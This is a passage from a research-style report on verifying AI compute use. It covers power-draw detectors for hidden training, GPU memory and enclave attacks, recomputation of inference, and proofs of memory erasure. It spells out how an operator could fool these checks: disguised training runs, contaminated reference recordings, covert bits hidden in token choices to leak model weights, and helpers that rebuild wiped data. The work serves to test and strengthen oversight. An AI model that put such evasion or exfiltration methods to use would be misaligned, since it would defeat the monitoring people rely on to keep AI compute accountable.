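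Lucid's founders also mentor researchers through MATS, a fellowship programme in AI safety. MATS's *Lucid Computing* describes a stream for the Winter 2026 cohort on hardware security, hardware verification and related policy. The stream's mentors are Lucid's chief executive, Kristian Rönn, and a co-founder, Greg Kollmer. Rönn used to work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kollmer helped build a wireless sensor network for detecting landslides.

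Applicants to the stream may propose their own projects. The suggested topics include checking which model ran on which hardware without exposing its weights, and working out which export controls such checks would make enforceable. Another is Sovereignty Certificates, an open standard for proving which jurisdiction a processor is in. Lucid contributes to that standard. Fellows might also study what an attacker with physical access can do to a machine that relies on confidential computing. It would help that research to have a place where researchers can open a server, but MATS doesn't mention the Sunnyvale cage. The fellowship and the Lab Access Program have separate applications, and no public document links them.

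### Whether the programme is still open, and who has used it

Lucid says applications are open, but its announcement is undated. The announcement was online by April 2026, and there is no public confirmation that Lucid still accepts visitors. It also mentions an AI infrastructure field guide that Lucid was still reviewing at the time.

Lucid doesn't name anyone who has used the cage, and web searches found no users and no publications from it. Some researchers may still have used it. They might have thanked Lucid only in a paper's acknowledgements, which an ordinary search could miss, or might still be writing up their work. But every user has to publish something, so a busy programme should by now have produced work that a search would find.

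Nexithon Technologies mentions a research cluster that Lucid hosts to give outside safety groups access to frontier hardware. This could be the Sunnyvale site with GPUs added, or a different facility. Lucid also plans to spend part of its new funding on a dedicated AI verification cluster, but hasn't announced whether it will be in Sunnyvale or whether outside researchers can install equipment there.

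## Experiments on single machines: power monitoring and hardware flaws

The Sunnyvale cage hasn't yet led to any published experiments, but researchers elsewhere have published results from single machines that they owned, rented or borrowed. Some tested whether a verifier could detect hidden training from the power a GPU draws. Others found flaws in the memory and processors that verification would rely on. Most of these experiments involved only a few chips, which limits what we can learn from them about a data centre.

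### Detecting work that the operator hasn't declared

Kimpson's 23.4 hours of recordings came from a single NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU with more memory than the H100. Amodo hosted the GPU and provided the sensor through its Side Channel Cloud. (A side channel is an unintended signal, such as power draw, that reveals what a computer is doing.) The sensor's coil was on the GPU's auxiliary power supply, and the equipment took about 200,000 readings a second. It missed any current that reached the GPU through its slot on the circuit board.

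In this experiment the operator declares three kinds of work: generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. Most detectors learn from labelled examples of training and of other work, so an operator can try to beat them with a disguise that wasn't among the examples. Kimpson's alternative, learning only from permitted work, is called one-class detection. It works as follows:

1. The verifier records the GPU doing each kind of declared work and cuts the recordings into five-second windows.
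2. Software reduces each window to 25 numbers, which describe features such as how fast the current fluctuates. None of them depends on how large the current is.
3. An algorithm called an isolation forest splits the windows at random into smaller and smaller groups, and repeats this 500 times. A window that resembles many others takes many splits to separate from them, while an unusual one takes few. The fewer splits a window needs, the higher its score.
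4. The verifier scores a second set of recordings of declared work, made on another day, and sets the threshold at the score that 5% of those windows exceed.
5. During monitoring, a new window starts every second. An alarm begins when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold, and ends after five in a row that don't.

One of Kimpson's five disguises alternated training with permitted inference, and another ran both at once. The other three changed the timing of the training steps or lowered the GPU's power limit. The detector flagged every window in which training and inference ran at once, and nearly every training window under the other four.

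Kimpson then tested the monitor on recordings from a separate day, which contained 192 bursts of training hidden among periods of text generation. The bursts lasted between five seconds and four minutes. The monitor detected all 188 bursts that the recording had not cut short, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the burst began, and Kimpson counted these as detections only where the monitor was mostly quiet between bursts.

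All of these bursts alternated with inference. Kimpson didn't test the continuous monitor on training that ran at the same time as inference, although one such run had come closest to evading detection. Its lowest window score was 0.658, against a threshold of 0.629, and a few windows of permitted work scored higher than that. The margin is thin, and an operator who could test disguises against the detector might do better, because these weren't designed to beat it.

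An alarm shows only that the GPU did something unlike its declared work. The alarm was also on for 99.8% of the time that the GPU ran undeclared non-AI work, and the monitor flagged a training run that discarded every update. Kimpson suggests treating an alarm as nuclear inspectors treat an anomaly, which starts an investigation but doesn't prove a violation.

### False alarms in a cluster of a thousand GPUs

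Investigating alarms takes inspectors' time, so the false-alarm rate matters almost as much as the detection rate. The April 2026 review *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no published study had measured the false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, one GPU would produce about 2.7 false alarms a day, and a cluster of 1,000 GPUs about 2,700.

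This estimate assumes that every GPU has its own sensor and the same constant false-alarm rate. It also assumes that the cluster does the same mix of work as Kimpson's GPU, which is unrealistic because that GPU was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and a cluster of a thousand H200s would be much busier. The one alarm came during idle time.

The monitor raised no alarms during text generation, but the test included only 28 minutes of it. The data are consistent with any rate from zero to 6.3 alarms an hour, Kimpson's upper 95% confidence limit. At that limit, a thousand busy GPUs would trigger about 150,000 alarms a day. The test day also included no prompt reading, so I would treat 2,700 as an illustration of how quickly alarms add up, not as a forecast.

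A verifier who cares only about large training runs could ignore alarms on isolated GPUs. Suppose each of the thousand GPUs is falsely in alarm 0.1% of the time, roughly the upper end of Kimpson's estimate for idle time. On average, one GPU would be in alarm at any moment. If the alarms were independent, the chance of ten or more GPUs being in alarm at once would be about one in nine million. But a software update or a hot afternoon could set off false alarms on many GPUs at once, and an experiment on one GPU can't show whether this happens.

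### How a bad reference recording can hide training

The reference consists of the recordings used to train the detector and those used to set its threshold. Both come from the operator's own GPU, so the operator could corrupt them.

Kimpson added just 90 seconds of training (18 windows) to the roughly 28 minutes of recordings used to set the threshold, and detection of the hardest disguised run fell from 100% to zero. The threshold is the score that 5% of the windows exceed. Training now made up 5% of the windows, so the threshold rose to match the training scores. Kimpson calls this a silent failure because the monitor raised no extra alarms during permitted work, so a verifier would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

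Contaminating the recordings used to build the detector also worked. When about four minutes of model training made up 7% of the recordings, the monitor stopped flagging ordinary full training altogether, though it still caught a lighter form that updates only a small part of the model.

Honest mistakes can have similar effects. In one test, the detector was trained only on text generation, but the recordings used to set its alarm threshold also included idle time. The monitor missed all 188 bursts. When Kimpson left idle time out of both sets, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time. This made the monitor useless, but the verifier would notice the failure.

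A verifier can check for silent failures by running some known training and seeing whether the monitor flags it. But a poorly chosen check would miss the failure. When the threshold recordings included those 90 seconds of training, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed the disguised run completely. The known training has to resemble permitted work about as closely as the operator's disguised training does, and the verifier may not know how close that is.

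No one has yet worked out how to supervise the reference recording on a machine whose software the operator controls. Kimpson compares the problem to checking nuclear warheads against a template, where the hard part is proving that the template came from a real warhead. A single visit to record references probably wouldn't be enough, because in an exploratory test, references made from about four minutes of text generation on one day flagged 29% of the text generation recorded on other days.

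### Detectors that learn from examples of training

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) took the more common approach of learning from labelled examples. They also used an H200 hosted by Amodo, and clamped a similar coil around its supply wires. They made 1,610 five-second recordings, using 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. These recordings are much shorter than Kimpson's but cover a much wider range of models, since Kimpson used a single model with 168 million parameters.

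Their detector distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in the GPU's power draw when the program updated the model's weights. The most successful disguise for training hid small, infrequent updates within long stretches of inference. A detector trained on other disguises, but not this one, caught it 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the brief power drop raised this to at least 98%. All the disguises slowed training, by 28–69% in the measured cases.

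Kimpson tested Gargiulo and Kulp's method, fitted to their published recordings, on the new data. When fitted without disguised runs, the detector missed the hardest disguised run entirely. Including disguised runs in the fitting let it catch that run, but it also labelled every window of permitted prompt reading as training. The two experiments sampled and filtered the current differently, so this isn't a fair comparison of methods. The results do suggest that a detector with excellent results on one set of recordings can fail on another, even when both come from the same type of GPU and sensor.

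Researchers who don't need a physical sensor can test many more machines. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the GPU's built-in readings of power, temperature and activity, so they could rent most of their hardware from cloud providers. They tested nine types of GPU, in groups of up to eight. Across 1,404 runs, their detector identified training with 98.2% accuracy. A detector trained on data from one type of data-centre GPU was usually more than 90% accurate on another, but one trained only on data from a consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre models.

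However, an operator who controls the software can falsify the built-in readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that future chips will prevent this. They checked the power readings against an external meter, a smart plug, but only on a local desktop computer. The evidence that is hardest to fake comes from a GPU model held by one company, and the broadest evidence relies on the built-in readings.

### How much hidden computing can a power meter rule out?

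Some agreements would limit the amount of computing as well as the type. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much undeclared work an operator could do without the total energy use looking suspicious. This is difficult to estimate because the energy used per operation varies. On an NVIDIA A100, it varied about 25-fold across the operations they measured, depending mostly on the number format.

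Suppose the verifier knows how many operations the operator declared, and has checked their format. The most hidden work that the energy reading can't exclude is

hidden operations = [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + overhead] / r_hidden

Here r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that a declared operation could plausibly use, r_hidden is the least energy that a hidden operation can use, and the overhead is the uncertainty about how much energy the GPU uses for other purposes.

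Declared work in a 16-bit format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, while a hidden 8-bit operation could use as little as 0.51. The A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the declared work uses 42% of that capacity, its power draw is uncertain by about 143 watts, and overhead adds another 41, for a total of 184. An operator who kept the declared work's energy use low could use those 184 watts to run about 360 trillion hidden operations a second, which is 1.16 times the GPU's whole 16-bit capacity. This is possible because the chip does 8-bit operations twice as fast, so the hidden work would just fit into the time left over.

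This worst case may not be achievable. When Kimpson and colleagues built a real schedule that matched the energy of an honest one, they hid work equal to 41% of the GPU's capacity. That is still a lot, so a project such as Lucid's, which aims to infer computation to within 10%, will probably need more than a power meter.

If the verifier reran the declared work on its own hardware, the bound could fall from 1.16 to 0.34. But the verifier would have to know the GPU's clock speed, because a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, which makes each operation use more energy. Without the clock speed, the bound stays at about 1. With several further assumptions about the GPU's state and the type of hidden work, the bound falls to 0.059.

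The researchers couldn't measure the effect of clock speed because they ran their experiments through Slurm on a platform that didn't let them fix the clock or cap the GPU's power. They relied instead on an estimate from published physics. This is a modest example of limited access restricting a result. The missing permission was a software setting, which a host could grant without giving anyone physical access to the machine.

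### From one GPU to a whole building

An agreement might allow meters only on racks or on a building's power supply, but large training runs could be easier to recognise there. The GPUs in a run all exchange results at the same time, so the building's power draw rises and falls about once a second.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. With a meter taking at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise varied the amount of work in each step and hid 73% of five-minute windows, but the method still caught 87% of these disguised runs within a day. In a small training test, the disguise also required 93% more computing to reach the same result.

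These numbers are encouraging, but all the power traces came from a simulation. Its training part drew on published measurements of real data centres. Its inference part was the researchers' own model, which they hadn't checked against real power traces. They plan to repeat the study with real GPUs and an external meter, but say that the hardware and set-up aren't currently available.

A single GPU would be a poor substitute for a cluster because it has no other GPUs to exchange results with. On one A100 drawing about 370 watts, the rhythm changed the power by only a few watts. The A100's power management also caused a slow fluctuation in power, which might trigger a false detection of training. This fluctuation should matter less in a large cluster because the GPUs' power controllers wouldn't be synchronised, but that also needs testing.

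### Bit errors in GPU memory

Verification also depends on computers that the verifier trusts, such as those that rerun declared work. If the prover supplies a program for the verifier to rerun, a flaw that lets the program tamper with the computer running it could allow the prover to falsify the check.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), from the University of Toronto, demonstrated a flaw of this general kind in an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud providers also rent out. It was the first attack on a separate graphics card to use Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips that lets a program change bits it isn't allowed to change. The attacker needed no physical access but had to be able to run ordinary programs on a GPU shared with the victim, and the GPU's error correction had to be off.

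The team changed eight bits across the four sections of memory they tested. A single changed bit was enough to cut the accuracy of image-recognition models by 56–80%. They reported the problem to NVIDIA in January 2025. NVIDIA confirmed it, asked for an embargo until August, and recommends turning on error correction.

Other groups soon found ways to use such errors to take over the whole machine. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then showed in *GPUThor* that error correction wasn't a sufficient defence. On four models of workstation GPU with error correction off, they produced between 72,000 and 377,000 errors per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the first study. With error correction on, their attack crashed an A6000 about once an hour on average, but could still give them full control of the machine. They told NVIDIA in April 2026, which asked for an embargo until 25 August, when it planned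 to issue a security notice.

The results varied widely between GPUs. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the 387 double-bit errors, which error correction can detect but not repair. A team with access only to an A4000 might have concluded that the problem was much milder. The paper does not report results for several cards of each model, so it is unclear whether A5000s in general are more prone to these errors or only the card tested.

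These tests don't show how an H100 would fare, because it uses a different, stacked type of memory called HBM. Researchers had found the same basic weakness in an older generation of HBM, but when *GPUHammer* came out, nobody had studied the newer generations because no open test equipment existed for them.

### Processors that protect data from their owner

In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven, working with the University of Birmingham, attacked the trusted execution environments in Intel and AMD server processors, the protected areas that confidential computing relies on. Their attack, Battering RAM, used a custom hardware module called an interposer, which cost less than 50 euros. Someone with physical access has to install it in the server. The researchers used it to extract sensitive information from the protected areas.

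Intel (2025) pointed out that the researchers assume an attacker with direct physical access to the hardware. According to SecurityWeek, this is why neither Intel nor AMD appeared concerned. Their view may be reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud provider, which guards its buildings and has little reason to attack its customers. It is less reassuring for compute governance, because the prover may own the building, employ the guards and have a strong motive to cheat.

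Battering RAM worked on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail, an attack that came about a month later and also works with the newer DDR5. It takes around three minutes and defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. The attacker must also control the operating system, which a prover normally would. TEE.fail's developers ran GPU jobs outside the protected area on a machine that still passed NVIDIA's attestation. The trustworthiness of Lucid's AI Passport therefore depends on the physical security of the server that issues it.

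The KU Leuven module was cheap, but the researchers also needed a server whose owner would let them open it and fit untested hardware. Experiments on AI servers require the same permission, and those servers cost far more, so I expect researchers have looked for physical flaws in them much less thoroughly.

### What a shared facility could add

A shared facility could record enough permitted work to measure a monitor's false-alarm rate reliably. Suppose a verifier wants no more than one false alarm a day from 1,000 GPUs, or one per 24,000 GPU-hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 72,000 GPU-hours of monitoring without a false alarm, which is more than eight years on one GPU but a month on a hundred. The recordings would need to cover many models and customers, since a month of one model generating text would be little evidence of the false-alarm rate on a commercial service.

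Testing several GPUs of each type would also show which results depend on the individual card. Kimpson and colleagues repeated their energy measurements on three more A100s of the same model and found differences of only 2–3%. Differences between GPU generations, cooling systems and firmware versions may be larger. A facility with meters on each GPU, each rack and the main supply could record the same training run at all three points to test the simulated results on real equipment.

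Hosts would have to accept losing some hardware. An error that can't be corrected makes the GPU unusable until someone resets it, and Lin and colleagues note that a card counts as defective after nine such errors in one section of memory. The team could test its attack with error correction on only one of its four GPU models, because the others were in the cloud and the provider offered no way to turn error correction on. A facility with a few expendable GPUs could allow this kind of work if it also had rules for disclosing flaws.

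Some users could work remotely. MATS's *Gabriel Kulp* describes a research stream in which fellows use a data-centre GPU already fitted with an oscilloscope on its power supply and an electromagnetic probe near the chip. They can read the sensors from the same program that runs their AI model, and they don't need experience with hardware. This spreads the cost of installing the instruments over many experiments. But a fault in the shared set-up, such as a coil that misses part of the current, as Kimpson's did, would affect every study that uses it. Important results should therefore be repeated at a second site with different equipment.

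I would most like to see an adversarial test of the reference recording. Kimpson contaminated the recordings with ordinary training that was not chosen to fool a witness. At a shared facility, one team could operate the GPU and try to slip 90 seconds of training into the recording, while another team supervised and tried to stop them.

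## Amodo's rack: recomputation and proof that memory has been wiped

A power monitor can raise an alarm when a GPU does something unusual, but it can't show that a particular model produced a particular answer. A verifier can check that by running the same job again. Amodo, which hosted the GPUs in both coil experiments above, is building a pilot of this approach on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, a method for comparing the recorded answers with a rerun. Amodo was still building it after the laboratories' statement of July 2026, and no results from the complete system seem to be public. The evidence so far comes from experiments on the parts, including Amodo's tests of a companion technique for proving that an operator has erased a machine's memory.

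### How recomputation works

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a full version of the procedure, which starts with the traffic fingerprinting described earlier:

1. **Record.** Taps capture the cluster's traffic, such as prompts and answers.
2. **Commit.** The verifier receives a signed hash of each record, and the prover keeps the records themselves.
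3. **Sample.** Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the prover has to produce the matching records.
4. **Re-run.** Computers with no outside connection repeat the chosen jobs. Confidential data never leaves the prover's site, even in encrypted form.
5. **Compare.** The verifier learns whether the outputs match, plus anything else the two sides have agreed to disclose.

The prover commits to every record before it knows which ones the verifier will choose, so it can't tidy up only those. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

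1 − (1 − p)^k

The total number of records doesn't matter, provided it is much larger than k. Cankaya (2026) calculates in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching a prover that falsified 0.1% of its records. That is enough to deter the prover described earlier, which had nine times as much to gain as to lose. But if only one record in a million were false, the same checks would find a false one about 0.3% of the time. Sampling is therefore effective against large-scale cheating but would usually miss a single forbidden job.

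The checks use much less computing than the work they cover. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, handles about two trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. Rerunning 3,200 requests of average length would take roughly a hundred-thousandth of the computing needed for a day's traffic.

### Why the same job can give different numbers

A GPU can produce different outputs from the same input, which complicates the comparison. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result back to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it first adds the two 0.4s to get 0.8, then adds that to 100, it rounds the result to 101.

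A GPU splits long sums among many small processing units. The split depends on the GPU type, the software version and the batch size (the number of requests the GPU handles together). On a busy service, the batch size changes from moment to moment.

The resulting errors are tiny, but a language model writes one token at a time and each token affects all the later ones. When two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding error can swap their order, which may change the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the highest-scoring token, and gave 80 different answers. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a milder case, in which four of 20 repeat runs on a fixed input differed from the original.

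An honest prover would therefore fail some exact comparisons, and a dishonest one could blame rounding for a real discrepancy.

### DiFR allows for small differences

Most AI services choose tokens partly at random. A common method adds a random number to each candidate's score and takes the highest total. The random numbers come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, called a seed. If an honest prover and the verifier use the same seed, only differences in rounding can lead them to choose different tokens.

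The verifier feeds the prompt and the prover's answer into its own copy of the model. Since the answer already exists, the model can process all of its tokens together, which is often three to five times as fast as writing them one by one. For each token, the verifier calculates

margin = highest total − total for the prover's token

The margin is zero if both sides would choose the same token, small if their choices were nearly tied, and large if they were far from tied. DiFR caps the margin so that a few extreme values don't dominate the average. The verifier averages the margins over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from honest runs.

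Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. More than 98% of tokens matched when the prover was honest. From 300 tokens of output, the verifier could tell almost perfectly whether the prover had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each, a common way to cut costs. Subtler changes took more tokens to detect, because a slightly altered model still produces the same token most of the time. For example, the verifier needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect that the prover had compressed only the data that the model stores about the conversation so far.

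The method was weaker when honest provers could use different types of GPU. Their margins varied more. For the largest model, the basic score no longer reliably detected a small increase in the randomness of the choices. Detection recovered when the verifier matched the prover's GPUs and software. Amodo's rack should suit DiFR in this respect because it has only H200s, the type Karvonen and colleagues used for their reference runs.

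A variant called Activation-DiFR compares short fingerprints of the numbers inside the model. It needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression, but the prover has to modify its software to save the fingerprints. It also can't show how the prover chose its tokens, because a prover could write any text, run the correct model over it and hand over valid fingerprints.

### Hiding data in the remaining differences

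Any tolerance for rounding gives the prover some freedom to choose between tokens, which it could use to send a hidden message. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) study how to stop an attacker from smuggling out a model's weights inside ordinary answers.

If a prover could choose freely between two tokens at 2% of positions, each choice could leak one bit, for an average of 0.02 bits per token. At that rate, leaking a terabyte of weights would take roughly 400 trillion tokens, or about 200 days of OpenRouter's traffic, while a gigabyte would take less than five hours. This would be too slow for most attempts to steal a frontier model, but fast enough to leak many smaller secrets.

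*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that recomputation would have to reduce the capacity of covert channels to below 0.01% to stop developers from smuggling out the text they need for secret training. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits. If the 0.01% is a share of those 17 bits, the limit is about 0.0017 bits per token, and 0.02 bits is around ten times too much.

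### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya argues that most of the apparent noise isn't random and that a verifier needn't tolerate it. Some GPU programs add partial results in whatever order they arrive, which varies between runs, but the others always add them in the same order under the same conditions.

To test this, Cankaya rented NVIDIA GPUs from two cloud companies and ran unmodified inference software on them. Under constant conditions, repeated runs matched to the last bit, even on different GPUs of the same model. The exceptions were some AI models with weights compressed to whole numbers. Cankaya traced the differences to programs that added results in the order they arrived.

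For software without such programs, the verifier needs a record of the GPU model, the exact weights, how the operator split the model across GPUs, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes often, and recording it takes one whole number per step.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates a GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. Language models consist mainly of feed-forward and attention blocks. The program reproduced every intermediate value that four types of NVIDIA GPU computed in the feed-forward blocks of a 4-billion-parameter model. It also matched all 71 million values compared in a test of an attention block. A verifier could therefore check the work without buying the prover's GPUs or trusting their manufacturer, which could matter to a country that US export controls bar from buying the best chips.

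Imitating a GPU is slow, but checking only a sample of requests keeps the work manageable. Cankaya's figures imply that about 30 server processors could check 3,200 average-length requests a day for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Checking ten times as many requests, each 100,000 tokens long, would take a few thousand processors.

Exact replay could also reveal some undeclared work. If a prover secretly added a request to a batch, the larger batch might change the rounding in the declared answers. However, some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, occasionally gave identical results. When the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size did not affect the results. The average prompt on OpenRouter has about 5,400 tokens, so a prover might be able to read extra prompts alongside the declared ones without changing the declared results.

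The prover could also switch to software that gives the same result at every batch size, as the Chinese company DeepSeek has done. This makes replay easier but hides the batch size completely. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software whose rounding reveals whatever the verifier needs to check.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a longer list of conditions to record, including the order of requests and the contents of caches, and warns that even a full record doesn't guarantee a match. Another option is to change the arithmetic. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a GPU program that uses only operations with exactly specified results. Its output was identical on three generations of NVIDIA GPU for the matrix multiplications that make up much of a model's computation. The verifier could then use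 a different GPU from the prover's, but only if the prover adopted the program.

DiFR is probably the easier method to deploy now because it tolerates an incomplete record. Exact replay would leave a cheating prover fewer excuses, since an output either matches or doesn't. However, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* points out that a cosmic ray can flip a bit, so the two sides would need an agreed procedure for investigating mismatches.

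All of these results are for inference. Amodo also wants to make claims about training verifiable, for example that it follows agreed code and data. Training is harder to check by exact replay because its software is more likely to add results in the order they arrive. Deterministic alternatives exist, and Cankaya notes that some frontier developers already prefer them.

### Proving that memory holds nothing else

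Recomputation checks the jobs that the prover declares. Between those jobs, the prover could train a model in secret, keep it in memory and leak it out slowly. Regularly wiping the memory would destroy the hidden work, provided taps prevented the prover from copying it elsewhere before the wipe and back afterwards.

In a proof of secure erasure, the prover fills the machine's memory with data that the verifier specifies. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations. If the prover can answer correctly every time, the data must be there, which leaves no room for anything else. The verifier needs this test because the prover controls the software, so the machine's report that a wipe succeeded can't be relied on.

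The verifier could send random data over the network. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates that a rack holds about 500 terabytes, which would take two to three hours to send at 400 gigabits per second. Amodo chose to send a short seed and have the machine generate the data itself. This removes the network delay, but a cheat could keep the seed, delete some of the data and recompute it on request, so the data has to be slow to recompute.

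Amodo took its solution from Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, who designed it for cheap internet-connected devices that might carry malware. The method arranges values, called labels, in a graph in which each label depends on earlier ones:

L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ))

Here L(n) is the label at position n, H is a hash function, and p₁ to pₖ are the positions that feed into n. Nobody can calculate a label without the labels it depends on. Bursuc and colleagues designed the graph so that long chains of dependence remain even if a cheat stores many of the labels. Extra processors don't help much with a chain, because each step needs the result of the one before.

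Labels near the start of the graph are easy to recompute, so the machine stores only "robust" labels, those that would take many hashes to rebuild. It discards the rest, which Amodo calls scaffolding, as it goes.

If a cheat has replaced 1% of the labels with its own data, each random question has a 1% chance of exposing it, and 230 questions would catch it 90% of the time. For the same chance of catching a cheat that had kept only 0.01% of the memory, the verifier would need about 23,000 questions, which would take 23 seconds at a millisecond each. The verifier must also calculate the correct answers, but it can do this in advance.

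### The time limit

The verifier sets a deadline for each answer that leaves enough time to read a label but not to rebuild it. The condition for security is

q < γ

where q is the number of hashes a cheat can compute before the deadline, and γ is the smallest number it needs to rebuild a missing robust label. Amodo's processor computed 40.9 million hashes a second. With a deadline of 1 millisecond,

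q = 40,900,000 × 0.001 = 40,900

In Amodo's graph, γ must be a power of two, so Amodo used the next one up, 65,536. Rebuilding a label would take about 1.6 milliseconds, which is too long.

This margin is small for a prover with a government's resources, because a processor that computed the hashes 1.6 times as fast would meet the deadline. Doubling γ would double the margin. By Amodo's rule of thumb for the size of the scaffolding, it would require only about 13% more hashing.

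A cheater could also try to use the machine's GPU to rebuild labels for the main memory. To prevent this, Amodo Design uses different hash functions for GPU memory and main memory. BLAKE3, the function for GPU memory, is fast on the GPU and relatively slow on the CPU. The function for main memory uses encryption instructions built into the CPU.

A prover might also get help from another computer. Software-based erasure protocols date from 2010, and *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) notes that all those up to 2019 required the prover to have no outside contact during the test. Bursuc and colleagues proved that erasure can be verified even if the prover has a helper with unlimited memory, as long as the helper is too far away to reply before the deadline.

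In a data centre, the helper could be in the next rack. Amodo notes that fast switches add only microseconds of delay, so a deadline of 1 millisecond wouldn't rule out a helper in the same building. Amodo chose 1 millisecond as a safe overestimate for calculating q, so the real deadline could be shorter, but a nearby machine might still be quick enough. The verifier would have to disconnect the neighbouring machines or wipe them at the same time. Amodo already requires the whole system to be wiped at once, because a prover could otherwise move its data between devices ahead of the wipe.

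### From 61 hours to minutes

The machine in Amodo's worked example has 130 gibibytes of memory, enough to hold about 4.4 billion labels of 32 bytes each. A single graph covering all of that memory would have 9.1 trillion labels, including the scaffolding, which is more than 2,000 times as many as the machine can store. Amodo calculates that computing them all would take about 61 hours at 40.9 million hashes a second.

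Splitting the memory into chunks, each with its own graph, reduces the hashing needed to fill it. The scaffolding for each stored label grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the number of robust labels in the graph. The base-two logarithm is about 32 for 4.4 billion labels and 16 for 65,536, so the hashing falls to a quarter, from 61 hours to about 15. The chunks are also independent, so different processor threads can work on them at the same time. If the 61 hours are for one thread and 32 threads share the work perfectly, the fill takes about half an hour.

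Chunks have a minimum size because in Amodo's construction the number of robust labels in a graph equals γ. With a γ of 65,536, a chunk is 2 mebibytes, and the example machine has about 66,600 chunks. A shorter deadline would allow smaller chunks. With a deadline of 0.1 milliseconds, q would be 4,090, and a γ of 8,192 would be enough and would reduce the hashing by about another third.

### What Amodo measured and what it estimated

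| Hardware | What Amodo did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer | Wiped the memory and an attached solid-state drive | Over 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory, and the whole drive |
| Machine with H200s and a 32-core processor | Measured hashing speeds and filled main and GPU memory in chunks | Fills far faster than the calculated 61 hours |
| One 1 TB solid-state drive | Filled it with hashes | About 1 hour 35 minutes |
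| GB200 tray, a server with newer NVIDIA chips | Nothing; scaled up from the results above | 43 minutes for memory, possibly over 24 hours with 15 TB of storage |

The Raspberry Pi test showed that wiping memory requires control over the operating system. An operating system normally gives a program only an indirect view of memory and may move the program's data to disk without notifying it. Amodo therefore had to build a stripped-down version of Linux and put the erasure program into the kernel. When the program overwrote memory that the system needed, the machine crashed. A testbed that lets users replace the operating system, such as CloudLab, might allow this work.

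The main difficulty with disks is that they can't sustain their advertised speed. Amodo's drive was rated at 4,000 megabytes a second, but it filled its fast cache after about 12 gibibytes and slowed to between 70 and 180 mebibytes a second. Writing 15 terabytes would take about a day at the test's average speed but just over an hour at the advertised speed, so the estimate depends heavily on how this one drive behaved. Amodo hopes to write to several drives in parallel, but still expects the volume of storage to be the main constraint.

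Amodo Design also had to correct its first published results because its calculation of the wipe time left out part of the requirement to store only robust labels. Since that requirement is the reason for the scaffolding, the mistake presumably made secure wipes look faster than they are. The figures here are corrected.

Amodo hasn't yet published timings for the questions and answers on the H200 machine, and it describes no attempt to cheat in any of its tests. It expects to leave less than 1 gibibyte unwiped on a large system for the operating system and drivers. That could still store half a billion 16-bit numbers, enough for a small model or a compact update to a larger one. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo hasn't worked out how to wipe it.

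### How often could an operator afford a wipe?

A machine can't do useful work during a wipe. If wiping a GB200 tray takes 43 minutes, a daily wipe would take up about 3% of its time and an hourly one about 72%, not counting the time to reload the system and the model. If wiping the disks adds a day, even a weekly wipe would take up about 14%.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping memory every few minutes, so that developers couldn't finish copying a secretly trained model to the machines that would run it. Amodo's method is much too slow for that, but a daily wipe could still limit how long a hidden project could continue without moving its data past the taps.

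Amodo is considering partial wipes, and data centres that keep storage separate from the GPU servers. With separate storage, the verifier could leave the disks out of the frequent wipes and use taps to monitor traffic between the disks and the servers. An operator could probably test this layout on a few servers, but would have to rewire them first.

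## A European cluster with an independent red team

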